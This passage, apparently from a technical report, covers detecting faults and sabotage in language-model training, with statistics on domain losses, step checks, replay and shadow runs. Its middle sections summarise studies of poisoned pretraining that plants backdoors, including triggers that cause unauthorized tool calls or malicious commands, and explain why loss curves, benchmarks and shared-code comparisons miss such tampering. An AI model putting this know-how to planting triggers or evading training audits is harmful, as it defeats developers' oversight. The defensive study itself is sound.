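Because neighboring tokens are related, ten of them may provide only as much information as one independent token, which would make every figure in the table ten times larger. But an ordinary held-out set may already be large enough, so the developer's main task is to label its text by subject. Four million random tokens would include about 400 from the damaged subject, enough to detect a rise in loss of about 0.36 nats when 546 domains are monitored.

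The labels have to be narrow, because averaging over a broad domain again dilutes the rise in loss. If the damaged subject makes up only a fifth of its domain, a rise of 0.5 nats on the subject raises the domain's average by 0.1 nats.

Seed noise limits how small a rise in loss can be detected, and more tokens can't lower that limit. For the web-trained models whose seeds differed most on code, mathematics and scientific papers, comparing two runs would reliably reveal a rise on such text only if it were at least roughly 0.12 to 0.22 nats. The 0.5-nat damage would still be detectable, but a subtler loss of skill might not be.

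The comparison model should also be trained with the same recipe. *xLSTM* (2024), which introduces a new model architecture, lists perplexities on 571 small domains for several models trained on the same amount of text. One of the new models had a lower loss than a Llama model of equal size, by about 0.04 nats on text from a biomedical research site but by only 0.001 on one sample from a message board. A developer who used one of these models as the baseline for the other would find many such gaps, even though nobody had damaged either model.

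### Correcting for many domains

The 546 domains in the table are those of *Paloma* (2023), a collection of test texts for language models. If a developer tests each of them at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a healthy run should set off about 27 alarms. As with a suite of benchmarks, the developer can divide the 5 percent by the number of tests:

rate per domain = 0.05/546, or about 0.009 percent

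Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. It holds even when domains overlap, as some of Paloma's do. The alarm threshold rises from 1.645 standard errors to 3.74, and the number of tokens needed per domain rises by a factor of 3.4. Testing at 20 checkpoints instead of one, for 10,920 tests in total, requires only another third more tokens. Monitoring many domains is therefore practical, provided the developer applies the correction before looking at the results.

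Small domains have noisier averages than large ones, and *Paloma* identifies this uneven sampling variance as a problem that needs more work. A fixed threshold in nats would raise most false alarms in the smallest domains, so the developer should set each domain's threshold in standard errors. Retesting a flagged domain on fresh text shows whether the alarm came from the choice of passages, but not whether a real difference between the two models came from a fault or from the random seed.

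### Poisoned documents

Domain splits can reveal damage when the damaged subject is on the developer's list. A backdoor is behavior that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. In a small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model answers questions about capital cities and normally ignores a wrong answer suggested by the user, but it agrees with the wrong answer almost every time when a certain phrase comes first. Its accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 88 percent.

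The best-known evidence on how little data a backdoor needs is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

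The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the greater dilution by learning from fewer examples.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Even if each of those tokens had a loss 10 nats above normal, they would raise the run's average training loss by only 0.000016 nats. One such document in a batch of SmolLM3's size would raise that batch's loss by about 0.007 nats, a third of the scatter estimated earlier. Logging the loss on each document would expose gibberish, but not a poisoned document written in ordinary prose.

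General performance hardly changed, though the benchmark evidence comes from experiments other than the 72 runs. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Its scores on eight benchmarks differed from the clean model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without poisoned examples and asked each version 100 easy science questions. The original model got 95 right, the clean fine-tuned version 50 and the poisoned one 75, so a developer who treated the lower score as a sign of tampering would have picked the clean version.

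### How far the result generalizes

Anthropic says the experiments covered "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that gibberish after a trigger doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy, such as stealing data. The original study also did not establish whether its backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a small simulation of that stage, further fine-tuning almost eliminated the switch to German in the Pythia model.

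Other behaviors need different amounts of data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make an unauthorized tool call, a request to run an outside program, after a trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned to do so reliably. As in Souly's experiments, the number of examples mattered more than their share of the data. Near the threshold, training loss was almost no help in telling whether the backdoor had formed. Four runs that differed only in seed had final losses within 0.007 of one another, yet they made the unauthorized call in anywhere from 23 to 99.7 percent of triggered requests.

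The share of poisoned text does matter for a shift in preferences that needs no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a 65-million-parameter model's preference for a favored name rose by 3.0 points when 0.001 percent of the tokens were poisoned and by 18.6 points at 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on instructions left about 40 percent of the effect in that model but less than 15 percent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

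In a follow-up on agents, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with size. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then gave the models clean post-training for command-line work. With one kind of trigger, the share of test prompts that produced a malicious command at least once in 32 attempts rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 92.7 percent in the largest. With another kind, the share reached only 10.5 percent.

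The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on ordinary benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent. The attack still had some success in the largest model when only 0.0005 percent of the text was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly's experiments. So post-training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor planted earlier, but none of these studies shows that 250 documents are enough for every behavior or every model.

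### What the undetectability theorem covers

The experiments show that particular tests missed particular backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every efficient test. The paper considers classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as a bank's model for approving loans. Its two main results rest on different assumptions.

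The first result applies to any classifier, but it assumes the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can use such functions to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier contains a signature check that changes the output when the input carries a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, so no benchmark, however large, can reveal the backdoor. The check is not designed to be hidden from someone who reads the model's internals.

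The second result holds even when the tester can see all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. These are networks with one hidden layer in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve and use as a basis for encryption. A similar result covers another type of one-hidden-layer network under a different assumption.

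Gradient descent changes all of a language model's many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their second result a proof of concept for this reason, and they leave open whether a pattern in the starting weights could survive such training. They also show that any network can be rewritten so that gradient descent never changes it. But the rewritten network's gradient would be exactly zero, and a developer who tried to train it further would see this at once in the gradient norm.

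A backdoor has a hidden rule that decides which inputs trigger it. A later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), shows that a defender can recover this rule if it entered training only through the labels of poisoned examples. In that case the training procedure can learn the rule from examples, so the defender can run the same procedure, given the model's weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used.

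However, the defender first has to obtain examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof provides no method for finding them or for detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, which someone who controls the training code could do. So neither result settles whether a defender with full access could always find a backdoor in a large language model.

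### Lost skills and unknown inputs

A model that has become worse at organic chemistry will do badly on organic chemistry questions no matter who asks them. If its accuracy on the subject falls by 20 points and its answers differ from a trusted model's on a quarter of the questions, a paired test needs about 40 questions to detect the drop, or about 130 per subject if the developer tests 546 subjects. Seed noise raises these numbers somewhat. Most of the work is writing questions for enough subjects.

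Adding test questions helps very little in finding behavior that depends on an unknown phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and a billion random attempts would cover less than a thousandth of a percent of them. The loss curve, the gradient norm and the benchmark average can all be normal because none of them measures the model's behavior on the trigger phrase.

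Some triggers are easier to guess. In *SilentCall* the trigger was the year in the system message, and in one of the agent experiments it was a company's name in a file path. A developer can look for triggers like these by running the same tasks with different dates, customer names, languages and file locations, and comparing the model's actions. This can only find triggers that involve the conditions someone thought to vary.

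A developer can also watch what the model does in use, when real inputs may supply the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. It caught every unauthorized call in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of the legitimate ones. All the unauthorized calls used the same command, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would catch other kinds of harmful action.

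## Checking steps and short stretches against a trusted reference

Final losses, forecasts and benchmark scores come from long training runs, and even healthy runs drift apart over that time. An engineer can avoid most of this noise by comparing a single training step with a trusted reference, meaning an implementation or result that doesn't come from the code under test. Two correct programs that start from the same weights and read the same batch should compute the same gradient, apart from rounding errors.

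### Rounding as the noise floor

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions affects the sum. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Software that splits a model across many GPUs adds numbers in a different order from software that uses one GPU, so the two rarely produce exactly the same gradients, even when both are correct.

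These differences stay small within one step. Storing a number in bfloat16 changes it by at most about 0.4 percent. Later steps amplify the differences, so the comparison has to come before they grow.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, timed both kinds of comparison on a real bug. When the software split a model across GPUs, it looked up the wrong embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The faulty run's loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct run's by 3 percent. Comparing the internal values of one step revealed the bug in 54 seconds.

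According to the same paper, a common rule of thumb for such comparisons is to accept a loss gap of a few percent. That tolerance would be far too loose for the final loss, because in the 70-billion-parameter example, a 3 percent rise corresponds to losing about 83 percent of the compute under the standard law.

### Many GPUs against one

TTrace, the system that found this bug, checks a model split across GPUs against the same model on a single GPU, where there is less code to get wrong. It gives both versions the same starting weights and data. During one step, it records the arrays of numbers that enter and leave each part of the network and joins the pieces from different GPUs so every array has a counterpart in the single-GPU version.

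TTrace estimates how much rounding error to expect by running the single-GPU version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of one rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much each part of the network amplifies such an error, and TTrace uses it to set a separate threshold for each array.

The method works only if the network doesn't amplify rounding errors too much. Jiang and colleagues prove that transformer layers probably have this property at the start of training, and that the expected error in the forward pass then grows only in proportion to the number of layers. In tests with up to 128 layers, errors in a correct program stayed near the size of a single bfloat16 rounding error. The two bugs they plotted caused errors about 100 times as large. The proof covers only freshly initialized models, so an engineer who checks a later checkpoint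 should measure the thresholds again.

An error in the first layer also changes everything computed after it. TTrace finds the source by repeating the step and overwriting each part's input with the same values in both versions, so that only the faulty part gives a different output.

The system detected all 11 silent bugs the team had collected from Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and a related NVIDIA library. It also found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. Some of the bugs made the software compute with the wrong inputs, and others made it fail to combine results from different GPUs.

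The single-GPU version has to fit on one device, so the team tested fairly small models. A passed test also applies only to the model and settings tested. TTrace would probably have missed SmolLM3's seeding bug, because it starts both versions from identical weights, replacing the faulty ones. Checking those weights directly would have been easy, because two unrelated sets of a million random weights typically have a correlation of about 0.001, and a shared seed makes it far higher.

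A mathematical proof can cover more than a test on one batch. TrainVerify, by Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), proves that a plan for splitting a model across devices is equivalent to the model's logical specification. But Jiang and colleagues point out that proofs of this general kind often leave out the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, which can also have bugs.

### Amazon's step check

The single-GPU and multi-GPU versions of a model often share code, so a bug in that code can affect both. Plumbline, the Amazon system described earlier, therefore uses a separate implementation as its reference, usually the Hugging Face code released with the model. Running the same library on different hardware isn't enough. Comparing CPU with GPU results could not have revealed 96 percent of the 31 silent PyTorch bugs that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in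 Deep Learning Libraries*.

Wen and colleagues keep the test small by using only the model's first layers, with their real weights. They include enough layers to cover every type. The training framework runs one step on fixed rows of text. The reference runs the same rows on a CPU with 32-bit numbers and processes each document separately, so it doesn't use the framework's GPU programs, its way of splitting the model, or its packing of several documents into one sequence.

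The check then compares gradients for each layer group, which contains the weights of one component, such as attention. If g is the framework's gradient and g_ref the reference's, the relative error is

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a group with two weights, a reference gradient of (3, 4) has length 5. If the framework computes (3.1, 4), the difference has length 0.1 and s is 2 percent.

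Plumbline measures two noise floors for s:

- F₁, the run-to-run floor, is the relative error between two runs of the unchanged recipe in the framework.
- F₂, the precision floor, is the relative error between the reference's own bfloat16 and 32-bit runs.

A layer group fails if

s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂)

For example, if F₁ were 0.5 percent and F₂ were 1 percent, the group would fail above 4 percent. The same rule applies to the loss per token on the document with the largest error. New layer types can run different code under different settings, so Plumbline repeats the step with one supported setting changed at a time and with short and long texts.

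Checking each group separately exposes errors that the total gradient norm would hide. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, when the software split the layers across eight GPUs, it added up the GPUs' contributions twice for some attention weights, giving them eight times their proper gradient. For those weights s is 7, or 700 percent. If they normally contributed a ten-thousandth of the squared gradient norm, the total norm would have risen by only 0.3 percent.

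A large s doesn't necessarily mean serious damage. AdamW largely cancels a steady eightfold increase, just as it does a doubling. No formula converts s into nats, so a developer who wants to know how much a fault raises the loss has to train small models with and without it.

### How well the threshold is calibrated

Wen and colleagues examined the step checks of three models on three frameworks. They found that s was at most 3.44 times the larger noise floor in runs with no known defect, and at least 4.35 times that floor in runs that had a known defect and failed.

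The first figure is only slightly below 4, so the rule raised no false alarms in these tests but could raise one on a new model. The second figure gives little information about missed faults, because every failed step is above 4 by definition and the figure leaves out any defects small enough to pass.

To measure what a check misses, a developer has to insert faults of known size and count how many the check catches. Plumbline does something similar wherever a tolerance could hide a fault. It inserts that fault into a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it detects the fault. A comparison that can't be completed counts as inconclusive, never as a pass. This rule matters even more against sabotage, because without it a saboteur could pass the check by breaking it.

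### What a falling loss concealed

At least 16 of the 32 silent problems that Plumbline found occurred in runs that passed the whole-run checks. The table shows which part of Plumbline first found each of the 61 problems.

| First found by | All problems | Silent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on data, loading, saving, the optimizer and export | 26 | 23 |
| Step check | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
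| Whole runs | 21 | 1 |

Most of the silent problems were outside the gradient computation. Eleven of them concerned how the framework turned conversations into tokens or which tokens it counted in the loss. When training GLM-5.3-Flash, for instance, one framework left out the token that ends a reply, so the model didn't learn when to stop. A step check that gives both programs the same tokens and labels can't reveal these problems. Plumbline's data check compares every row with one built from the model's official format and requires an exact match.

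The 92 percent of sampled weights mentioned earlier failed to change because their updates were lost to rounding. The optimizer stored its results in bfloat16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005, so AdamW's update to each weight was about that size per step. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. A change smaller than half that gap rounds back to the old value, and these updates were about twelve times smaller than half the gap.

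At this learning rate, only weights smaller than about 0.002 can change. A common choice for starting weights is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the weights follow that curve, 92 percent of them cannot change, the same share that Wen and colleagues measured. The loss can still fall because the remaining weights still change. Plumbline's optimizer check recalculates the update with 64-bit numbers, where the weights do change.

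The resumed run mentioned earlier, which lost its optimizer step count, was training GLM-5.3-Flash. AdamW needs this count to correct its running averages of the gradient, m, and the squared gradient, v, which start at zero and are too small in the first steps. It divides m by 1 − β₁^t and v by 1 − β₂^t, where t is the step count and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients lose weight in each average.

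If the step count t restarts at 1 while the moving averages are intact, the first update is the wrong size. With β₁ = 0.9, it is about a third of its proper size when β₂ = 0.999 and more than twice its proper size when β₂ = 0.95.

The resulting difference in loss was as large as 3.7 percent, against noise of 0.02 percent, but it was visible only because someone had an uninterrupted run for comparison. Plumbline found the fault without such a run, by making a bitwise comparison of each GPU's state right after saving and its state after loading. This check does not require a noise floor, because saving and loading should change nothing.

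### Rules that healthy runs obey

Some faults break a rule that every correct run follows, so an engineer can find them without a second implementation. For example, an optimizer step must change the weights, and the program must clear the old gradients before computing new ones. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, which learns such rules, called invariants, by observing clean example programs and then checks them throughout a live run.

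The team's main example comes from BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The software split most layers across GPUs but kept a full copy of some small ones on each. Because of a bug, gradient clipping affected the small layers only on the first GPU, so the copies slowly diverged. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the fault went unnoticed for 10 days.

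The damage would have appeared when someone merged the copies into one model. In a small reproduction, merging them raised the held-out loss by 1.1 percent after 2,000 steps and by 3.1 percent after 4,000. TrainCheck found the bug one step after clipping first took effect. It compares hashes of the weights, so a difference of a hundred-millionth in one value breaks the rule that copies must stay equal.

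That rule must not apply to weights that the software splits, because the pieces are supposed to differ. TrainCheck works out such conditions by comparing cases in the example programs where a rule held with those where it failed. For BLOOM's bug, it needed only a run on two GPUs to learn both the rule and its condition.

TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors in a test, each within one step of the cause taking effect. Alarms based on the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught only two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck missed a run that stopped early because the software had miscounted the total steps, and a checkpoint that was missing some weights. It also helped uncover six previously unknown bugs.

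TrainCheck's false alarm rate on healthy programs was below 2 percent when it had learned its rules from five or six similar programs. Someone still has to separate real violations from false ones. In one faulty program, only 52 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were real. Checking 100 rules typically slowed realistic training jobs by less than 2 percent.

Hashes show whether two arrays are equal but not how far apart they are, so TrainCheck can't measure numerical accuracy. It also can't inspect compiled code or GPU programs written in other languages. If such a program gave slightly wrong results on every GPU, the copies would still match. Finding that fault requires an independent calculation like the one in Amazon's step check.

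Simpler tests cover much less. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes 18 checks that run on one batch before training, such as whether every weight receives a gradient. The median run takes one second, and the tool detected 78 percent of the bugs inserted into 191 previously unseen models. But it could detect only 3 of the 18 silent errors in TrainCheck's public collection, because most of the others arise in distributed training, compilers and frameworks.

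### Replaying a stretch bit for bit

A step check tests whether the code is correct, but not whether the production machines ran that code on the recorded data. To check this, a developer can load a saved checkpoint, train again for perhaps 100 steps on the same data and compare the resulting weights with the recorded ones. If the software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, every bit should match, so the developer only needs to compare hashes of the two sets of weights.

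The checkpoint has to include everything that affects the next step: the weights, the optimizer's averages and step count, the positions in the data and in the learning-rate schedule, and the state of the random-number generator. The replay also needs the same software versions, type of GPU, division of the batch and arrangement of GPUs, because any of these can change the order of additions. The GPU programs must also add numbers in a fixed order, but many fast ones add partial results in whatever order those results are ready.

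An exact comparison can catch errors that fall within a test's tolerance. A test with a 4 percent threshold would have passed every step on 12 of the 15 faulty machines discussed earlier, whereas with an exact comparison, any difference from the healthy machine's result was enough to show a fault.

Deterministic training is often slower, as PyTorch's documentation notes. This is because a fixed order can force processors to wait for one another or use a slower method. The slowdown depends on the model and hardware, so a developer has to measure it. If it reduced the number of training tokens by 5 percent in the 70-billion-parameter example, the final loss would rise by about 0.0014 nats, as much as it would from some of the faults that replay is meant to find. But exact repeatability also makes accidental faults easier to trace.

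Auditors may not have the same type of GPU as the developer. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh described a way to get identical results on different types. Both sides calculate with more precision than they need and round the intermediate results, which removes most of the differences caused by hardware. A difference remains only if a value lies almost exactly on a rounding boundary. If numbers round to the nearest whole number, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 but 2.5001 becomes 3. The developer records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

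The researchers reproduced training exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with an image model of 23 million parameters and a language model of 117 million. Both models are tiny compared with a frontier model, and the extra precision requires more compute.

A replay that uses the same altered code as the production run reproduces the alteration and matches the run perfectly. The auditor should therefore build the software independently from reviewed source code and test that code with a step check. The replay can then reveal whether the production run used different code.

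### How many stretches to replay

Replaying the entire run would double its cost, but a random sample can catch a fault that occurs often. Suppose a fault is present in a share f of the stretches, and replaying a faulty stretch always reveals it. A randomly chosen stretch is free of the fault with probability 1 − f, and k independently chosen stretches are all free of it with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding the fault is therefore

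1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 percent of the stretches are faulty, replaying 59 chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^59) of including at least one faulty stretch. When the faulty fraction f is small, reaching the same chance takes about 3/f replays.

| Share of stretches with the fault | Replays for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

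If a replay reveals the fault in only half of the affected stretches, the developer should replace f with f/2. For a fault in 5 percent of the stretches, the number of replays needed rises from 59 to 119.

The example run has about 590,000 steps, or 5,900 stretches of 100 steps each. Replaying 59 of them takes 1 percent of the run's training compute, but every stretch needs a saved starting point. With a typical optimizer, the full training state of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 1 terabyte, so saving all the starting points takes about 5,900 terabytes. Stretches of 1,000 steps cut storage to about 590 terabytes, but replaying 59 of them takes 10 percent of the compute.

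The developer must choose the stretches at random and only after the run has recorded the hashes for all of them. The developer should store the hashes where nobody who controls the training machines can change them. The final hash of each stretch should equal the starting hash of the next. Checking this for the whole run takes almost no compute and catches changes made to the weights between stretches.

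Random replay is poor at finding a single event. If one of 590 stretches is faulty, replaying 59 of them at random finds it only 10 percent of the time. Replay can't detect poisoned documents, because it uses the same documents and produces the same result. The developer has to examine the data to find them.

### Faults outside a short comparison

Some faults appear only with the full model, long texts or many steps. All nine length-dependent problems in Plumbline's results first appeared in whole runs. In one, a layer's memory use grew with the square of the text's length, and a run that included a 67,877-token text ran out of memory at its second step. Most of these failures were obvious, but the error in Celerity's loss kernel was silent and occurred only at certain microbatch sizes. A step check should therefore use the production run's exact settings and test checkpoints from later in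 the run.

Small errors can also add up. Rounding errors often point in different directions from one step to the next and partly cancel, while a fault may push the same weights the same way every time. Suppose random rounding errors are 1 percent as long as the gradient, and a fault adds a constant error of 0.5 percent. Every step would then pass Amazon's rule with a noise floor of 1 percent.

Averaging the difference vectors g − g_ref over 400 batches shrinks the random part by a factor of √400 = 20, to 0.05 percent, while the constant part remains 0.5 percent. The developer has to average the vectors rather than s, because s is never negative and its values can't cancel. Each test should start from the same trusted weights so that earlier errors don't grow. The developer also needs to average the errors of a trusted low-precision program in the same way, since correct code can round consistently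 in one direction too.

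## Designing shadow runs

A check on a single step can't show how much a fault harms the model over a whole run, and it misses faults that appear only over many steps or in the full model. To cover these cases, a developer can do shadow runs, which train extra models purely for comparison. Shadow runs are expensive, so the developer has to decide how many to do, how large to make the models, and what they may share with the suspect run.

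### One run against several

Suppose a developer has one production run and trains m shadow runs with the same recipe. If s is the standard deviation of the final loss between runs, the production run's loss has a variance of s² and the average of the shadow runs has a variance of s²/m. The difference between the two has a standard deviation of s × √(1 + 1/m). With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and 80 percent power, the minimum detectable difference is

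2.49 × s × √(1 + 1/m)

Adding shadow runs shrinks the 1/m term but not the 1, which represents random variation in the production run itself. The threshold therefore can't fall below about 2.5 standard deviations, however many shadow runs there are.

The table applies the formula to the 70-billion-parameter example with s = 0.001 nats. The last column is for a developer who has to estimate s from the shadow runs.

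| Shadow runs | Detectable rise, s known (thousandths of a nat) | Compute-equivalent loss | Detectable rise, s estimated (thousandths of a nat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 12% | no estimate possible |
| 2 | 3.0 | 10% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 10% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 9% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 9% | 2.8 |
| no limit | 2.5 | 8% | 2.5 |

If the developer knows s, using three shadow runs instead of one triples the compute needed and lowers the detection threshold by less than a fifth. The extra runs help more when s is unknown, because two runs give a very poor estimate of it. If s were 0.0003 nats, as in the least noisy group of full runs described earlier, three shadow runs would detect a degradation equivalent to losing about 3 percent of the compute.

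### Five designs

Full repeats of a large run are rare. Gao and colleagues ran each of their pretraining experiments only once because of the cost, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. The next table compares two kinds of full repeat with three designs that use less compute. It lists the compute for each as a share of the production run's.

| Design | Cost | Can expose | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
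| Full repeat with a new seed | 100% | faulty machines, a bad restart, code that only the production job ran | faults in shared code or data |
| Full repeat with the same seed and data order | 100% | the same, and any deviation at all if the software is deterministic | faults in shared code or data |
| Branch of 5,900 steps from a saved checkpoint | 1% | sudden damage after an update or restart | faults already in the checkpoint, slow waste late in the run |
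| Three small models, rerun after a software change | 1.1% | damage from the change that also occurs in small models | faults that need the full model, faults older than the reference |
| Model a tenth the size on an independent software stack | 1%, plus the work of writing the stack | faults in the training software | errors in data and instructions that both stacks use |

Using the same seed and data order gives a cleaner comparison without extra compute if the software is deterministic and nothing has changed, because any difference between the runs is then a fault. Otherwise it removes very little noise. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which identical training runs with fixed seeds still differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points.

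Research on ensembles supports the same conclusion. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, which helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues got most of the benefit when they varied only the initial weights or only the data order, so models that share one of the two evidently still end up quite different.

### Short branches

A shadow run starts from a checkpoint of the production run and continues for a limited number of steps with trusted code or on trusted machines. If it reads the same batches as the production run, the variation between batches mostly cancels when the two losses are subtracted. In the earlier estimate, the raw training loss varied by 0.02 nats from step to step. If the two models' losses on a single token typically differ by 0.5 nats, their average difference over a batch of SmolLM3's size varies by only about 0.0003 nats.

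Branches are good at finding faults that do their damage quickly, such as the lost step count in the resumed run described earlier, but poor at finding faults that waste part of each step, especially when the branch starts late. Suppose a fault makes the 70-billion-parameter model learn 10 percent less from each step than it should. Ignoring the learning-rate schedule, the loss law predicts that a faulty branch of 5,900 steps finishes 0.006 nats behind a healthy one if both start 1 percent of the way into the run. If they start halfway through, the gap is only 0.00007 nats, far too small to detect. A developer with the compute for a few branches should use most of it on branches that start early in the run.

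The branch also has to be long enough for a difference to show. Jiang and colleagues timed one bug whose loss curve took about 4,000 steps to separate visibly from a correct run's, so a 1,000-step branch could easily have looked fine.

The tolerance matters as much as the length. According to Wen and colleagues, NVIDIA's checklist for adding models to one of its training libraries requires a resumed run to stay within 1 percent of an uninterrupted one. If that means 1 percent of the loss, the check would catch a badly broken restart, but a 1 percent gap at the end of the example run would be equivalent to losing half the compute.

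### What a tenth of the compute can buy

With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model with a tenth of the parameters trains on a tenth of the tokens, so it needs a hundredth of the compute. Bergsma and colleagues give this as one reason to train a family of models at the same ratio. A developer that sells several sizes can use the training runs of its smaller models for some of its comparisons, with almost no extra compute.

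Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model sets aside 10 percent of the production run's compute. That is too little to repeat the full run, but enough to train ten 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens each. The developer trains five with a trusted version of the software and five with the new version. If s is again 0.001 nats, the two-group formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 0.0016 nats.

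At this size the reducible loss is 0.356 nats, so a rise of 0.0016 nats is equivalent to wasting 2.4 percent of the compute, or 2.7 percent if the developer has to estimate s from the ten runs. A full repeat takes ten times as much compute and can detect only waste of 12 percent or more. The small models are more sensitive partly because the developer can average over several runs on both sides of the comparison, and partly because wasting the same share of compute raises their loss more than twice as much as it raises the full-size model's.

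A still smaller model, with about 900 million parameters, can be trained with 10^20 operations, or 0.017 percent of the production run's compute. A hundred such runs would use 1.7 percent and, with the same s, would reveal a loss of about 0.4 percent of the compute. Small, briefly trained models are probably noisier, which would raise the 0.4 percent figure. All of these comparisons test the software and not the production run, so they can't reveal a faulty machine in the main cluster or a problem like SmolLM3's data index, which slowed training only when the planned run was long enough.

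The developer should compare models of the same size directly rather than through a fitted curve. When Kim and colleagues repeated a fit with three seeds, the estimated floor moved by up to 0.02 nats, more than ten times the smallest difference that the ten 7-billion-parameter models can reveal.

Very small models are also more sensitive to their settings. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million parameters in under an hour on one GPU, which makes hundreds of repeats practical. They found that 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character (another unit of loss) of the best achievable result at this size, compared with 28.1 percent for models with 134 million parameters. A legitimate software change that slightly shifts the best learning rate could therefore visibly harm the smallest models and barely affect the large one. If an alarm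 goes off only at the smallest size, the developer should retune the settings before suspecting sabotage.

A rerun is necessary after library updates as well as after changes to the developer's own code. Wen and colleagues cite a study of deep-learning software in which half of the bugs involving dependencies appeared in a different package from the one that introduced them.

If each version is compared only with the one before, twenty successive losses of 1 percent can each go undetected and compound to 18 percent. The developer can prevent this by keeping one old, trusted version runnable and comparing every new version with it too. The developer should also re-evaluate the old models each time, so that a change in the evaluation isn't mistaken for a change in the models.

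### The shared-fault problem

All the statistics so far assume that the shadow runs are free of faults. If a fault raises the loss of the production run and of every shadow run by the same amount δ, it adds δ − δ = 0 to the difference between them, so adding shadow runs reduces the noise in the comparison but does not reveal the fault.

A forecast can fail in the same way. Suppose someone alters the shared training code so that every run wastes 10 percent of its compute. The developer, who doesn't know this, trains three small models and extends the curve to the production run. With the example constants, the losses are:

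| Compute (operations) | Loss with trusted code | Loss with altered code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.5536 | 2.5676 | 0.0140 |
| 10^21 | 2.3057 | 2.3150 | 0.0093 |
| 10^22 | 2.1412 | 2.1473 | 0.0061 |
| 5.9 × 10^23 (production run) | 1.9739 | 1.9769 | 0.0030 |

The altered losses fit the law perfectly because the waste multiplies every reducible loss by the same factor, 1.019. The fitted curve keeps the same floor and exponent, and only its height changes. It predicts a final loss of 1.9769 for the production run, which matches the actual result.

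The other comparisons also show no discrepancy. A full repeat with the altered code ends at 1.9769, within seed noise. The normalized loss curves of the small and large models still collapse onto a single curve, because the same factor cancels when each curve is divided by its final value. Replaying the run with the same code reproduces every bit.

The fault is visible only in the trusted-code column, which the developer doesn't have unless it trained those models separately. If it did, the best place to look is the first row, where the difference is almost five times as large as in the production run.

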